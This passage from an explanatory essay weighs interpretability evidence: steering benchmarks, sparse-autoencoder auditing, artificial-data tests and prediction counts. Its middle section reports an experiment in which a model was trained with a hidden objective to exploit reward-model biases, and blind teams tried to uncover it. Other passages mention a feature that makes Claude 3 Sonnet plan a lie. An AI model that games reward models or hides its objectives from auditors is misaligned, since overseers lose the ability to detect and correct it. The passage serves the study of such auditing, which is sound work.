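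Templeton and colleagues thought that steering with a difference between average activations might work as well as steering with features if it used more examples than their one or two prompts. In AxBench, this method used 72 examples for each average and scored higher than features, though both scored far below prompting. The test should have favored features, since its concepts came from the features' own labels. But Wu and colleagues note that these labels often describe particular words and miss broader meanings, which probably explains part of the result.

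Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, got better steering results by choosing features more carefully. They used tagged posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, to find features that fired often in posts with a given tag, such as "baseball", and seldom in others. They then kept features that seemed likely to affect the output and took the 50 best matches. On several of the sites, steering with these features scored close to AxBench's figure for LoRA, but below prompting.

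The comparison with LoRA somewhat favors the sparse autoencoder, because LoRA's score comes from AxBench's original concepts. Prompting scored higher on the new, simpler labels than on those concepts, so LoRA might have too. Jørgensen and Hansen also kept only the best matches, so their result shows that a dictionary contains some features that steer well, but not how common they are.

They also found that steering was only modestly worse when they chose features based only on when the features fired, ignoring their likely effect on the output. These features still tended to make the model write about the right subject, so for topics like baseball, a well-matched label is a fair guide to what a feature does. Lying may be different, since DeLeeuw and colleagues could suppress talk of bananas but not false claims about a player's faction.

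A feature can have the claimed effect even if prompting works better. The secrecy feature would still make Claude 3 Sonnet plan a lie if a one-line instruction did the same. But the comparison can refute the claim that researchers needed a dictionary to get the result. Whether a prompt or a probe can replace the dictionary depends on the purpose, because both require someone to name the concept first. When researchers already know what they want to detect, simpler methods usually do at least as well, as Kantamneni and colleagues found for probes on 113 datasets.

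### A hidden objective planted in a model

The case for features is stronger when nobody knows what to look for. To test this, researchers can train a flaw into a model and ask people who don't know about it to investigate. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, Anthropic, March 2025) describes such an experiment. Reward models score a language model's answers during training. The researchers used invented documents to teach a model that reward models have particular biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate in them. They then trained the model to exploit some of these biases, and it also began to exploit others that appeared only in the documents.

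Four teams looked for anything worrying in the model and tried to explain its cause. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data discovered the objective, but the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not. The successful methods included sparse autoencoders, whose features helped auditors find training documents that described the biases.

The experiment is evidence that features can help people find a problem they had not thought of. But the successful teams also searched the training data directly and tested the model's behaviour, so it doesn't show that features were necessary. It also can't separate the value of access to the weights from the value of access to the training data, since the fourth team had neither.

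A newer experiment, the May 2026 test of Anthropic's natural language autoencoders described earlier, comes closer to separating them. The model had a similar flaw, which The Decoder describes as sycophancy towards reward models. Without the training data, automated investigators found this flaw in 12% of runs with the natural language autoencoders and almost never with sparse autoencoder tools. This suggests that much of the success in 2025 came from the training data, though the comparison is loose because human teams did the earlier audit.

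The value of a 12% success rate depends on whether auditors can check the answers. If runs were independent, 20 of them would have a 92% chance of including at least one correct explanation:

$$1 - 0.88^{20} \approx 0.92$$

But most of the 20 reports would be wrong or inconclusive. That could be acceptable when the aim is to find a problem, because a further experiment can often confirm the right report. Finding nothing in a single run would be weak evidence that the flaw is absent, since a run would miss it 88% of the time. The method is also expensive to run and reads only one layer at a time.

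Planting a flaw in a model is useful because researchers then know what auditors should find. But one flaw is only one case, and a method that finds a bias learned from documents might not find a habit the model picked up another way. To estimate a detection rate like the one assumed in the earlier calculation about absence, researchers would need to plant many different flaws. If auditors found 12 out of 20, the estimated rate would be 60%, with a margin of error of about 21 percentage points. The test should also include models with no planted flaw, to measure how often auditors report a problem that isn't there.

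### Artificial data with known features

Artificial activations let researchers count every missed feature, but they are less realistic than activations from a real model. In the earlier experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, most designs recovered few of the known directions, and the features occurred independently. Korznikov and colleagues also tested the same designs on SynthSAEBench, a 2026 benchmark whose artificial features are correlated in more realistic ways.

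It measures recovery by finding, for each true direction, the highest cosine similarity with any learned feature, and then averaging these values. A TopK dictionary with 20 active features explained 89.7% of the variance and had an average similarity of 0.64. A BatchTopK dictionary with 100 active features explained almost the same share, 89.1%, but its average similarity was only 0.49. Someone who compared the two by variance explained would have thought them equally good. (An average of 0.49 doesn't mean that the dictionary recovered 49% of the features, since even a random direction has some similarity to its nearest neighbour.)

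The results depend heavily on how many features the artificial data has per dimension. In a toy experiment by Heap and colleagues, with 512 features in 256 dimensions, dictionaries recovered the features almost perfectly when the sparsity penalty was right. Korznikov and colleagues used 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, or 32 per dimension instead of two. Nobody knows the ratio for a real language model, so we can't assume that the recovery rate from either experiment applies to one. TopK's advantage in the artificial data also did not appear on real activations, where versions of it with random parts again performed almost as well as the fully trained one.

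Artificial data can show that a measure is misleading, or that a method fails under conditions where it should work. A method that works on artificial data may still fail on a real model, where the superposition hypothesis could be wrong.

### Predictions made in advance

Unlike these tests, which replace a real case with something more controlled, prediction can test an account of the real model directly. Researchers write down what they expect to happen after a new intervention or on a new kind of input, run the experiment, and count the wrong predictions. The best predictions are ones that would be wrong if a rival account were true. Many accounts would imply that altering the Texas features on the Dallas question makes "Austin" less likely. The two-step account implied a more specific result, that replacing them with California features would produce "Sacramento", and the experiment confirmed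 it.

In Anthropic's study of natural language autoencoders, descriptions of a model's activations led researchers to examples in its training data. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The Decoder reports that the descriptions suggested the model had inferred early in the prompt that the user's native language was Russian. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired English prompts with answers in other languages, and they later found such examples. The descriptions could have led them to these examples even if many details were inaccurate.

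Failed predictions are just as informative. Anthropic thought that strengthening the "unsafe and risky code" feature might encourage misconduct, and the DeepMind team thought that features would beat linear probes on unfamiliar harmful prompts. The opposite happened in both cases. Because the researchers had stated their expectations, the results showed that their picture of the features was wrong or incomplete.

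A few successes leave a lot of room for error. If *n* predictions all hold, the highest failure rate that is compatible with this result at the usual 95% confidence level is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n} \quad \text{for large } n$$

After three successes and no failures, the account could still fail on up to 63% of similar cases, at 95% confidence. The limit falls to 14% after 20 successes and 1% after 300. These limits assume that the researchers drew the cases at random from the range they make claims about. Published interventions on attribution graphs don't meet this condition, because the researchers chose which prompts to present and usually tried several layers before picking the one with the largest effect.

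### Six questions for a finding

These tests lead to six questions that a reader can put to any result from a dictionary:

1. What range of inputs does the claim cover?
2. How many relevant cases or parts does the analysis miss?
3. How large is the part that it leaves unexplained?
4. Does another dictionary, or another choice of units, give the same answer?
5. Does a simpler method, or a random dictionary, do as well?
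6. Did predictions made in advance hold, and how many failed?

The table applies them to four findings from earlier sections. The attribution graph is the one for the capital of the state containing Dallas.

| Question | Secrecy feature | Harm feature behind "cannot" | Dallas graph | 34-million-feature dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | A few prompts | One token of one reply | One prompt | One layer, on varied text |
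| Misses | Not measured | Not measured | Inactive features, and how attention chose its targets | About 40% of London boroughs; total unknown |
| Remainder | Not measured for secrecy | Not measured for refusal | Visible as error nodes | Up to 35% of variance |
| Other units | Not tested | Not tested | Similar path through neurons in Llama 3.1 8B | Features split as dictionaries grow |
| Simpler rival | Difference between one or two prompts failed; larger sets not tried | In other models, one direction controls refusal | Tracing neurons needs no transcoder | Near-random directions explain almost as much variance in Gemma 2 2B |
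| Predictions | Steering fitted the label; no count of misses | Rests on a linear estimate | Interventions held, on a chosen example | Frequency rule described the results afterwards |

The secrecy feature finding is a demonstration by every test in the table. It supports the claim that Claude 3 Sonnet can plan a lie when someone forces the feature's activation up, and that claim doesn't need a measure of coverage. The finding gives no estimate of how often the model lies without this intervention.

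The harm feature finding is slightly more systematic than a single striking example, because Templeton and colleagues ranked the feature against the other active features in the dictionary by their estimated contribution to the word "cannot". But the ranking can't include anything the dictionary failed to represent, and it applies to one word in one reply.

The Dallas graph shows how parts combine and marks what it leaves unexplained, but only for a single prompt. The large dictionary covers a wide range of text and comes with an overall measure of its error, but it doesn't explain how the model uses any of its features. The dictionary is a systematic description of one layer's activations, though it is only a demonstration when used as evidence about any behaviour. Combining the two would not automatically produce a systematic map, because a graph for one prompt can't show which of the dictionary's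 millions of features interact on other prompts.

Researchers could extend the Dallas finding fairly easily. They could pick a city at random from each of the 50 states, predict the effect of replacing the state features, and count the failures. If all 50 predictions held, they could put the failure rate for similar questions below about 6%. The same procedure would be much harder for deception, because researchers would need to draw cases from a list of the ways a model might deceive, and nobody has one.
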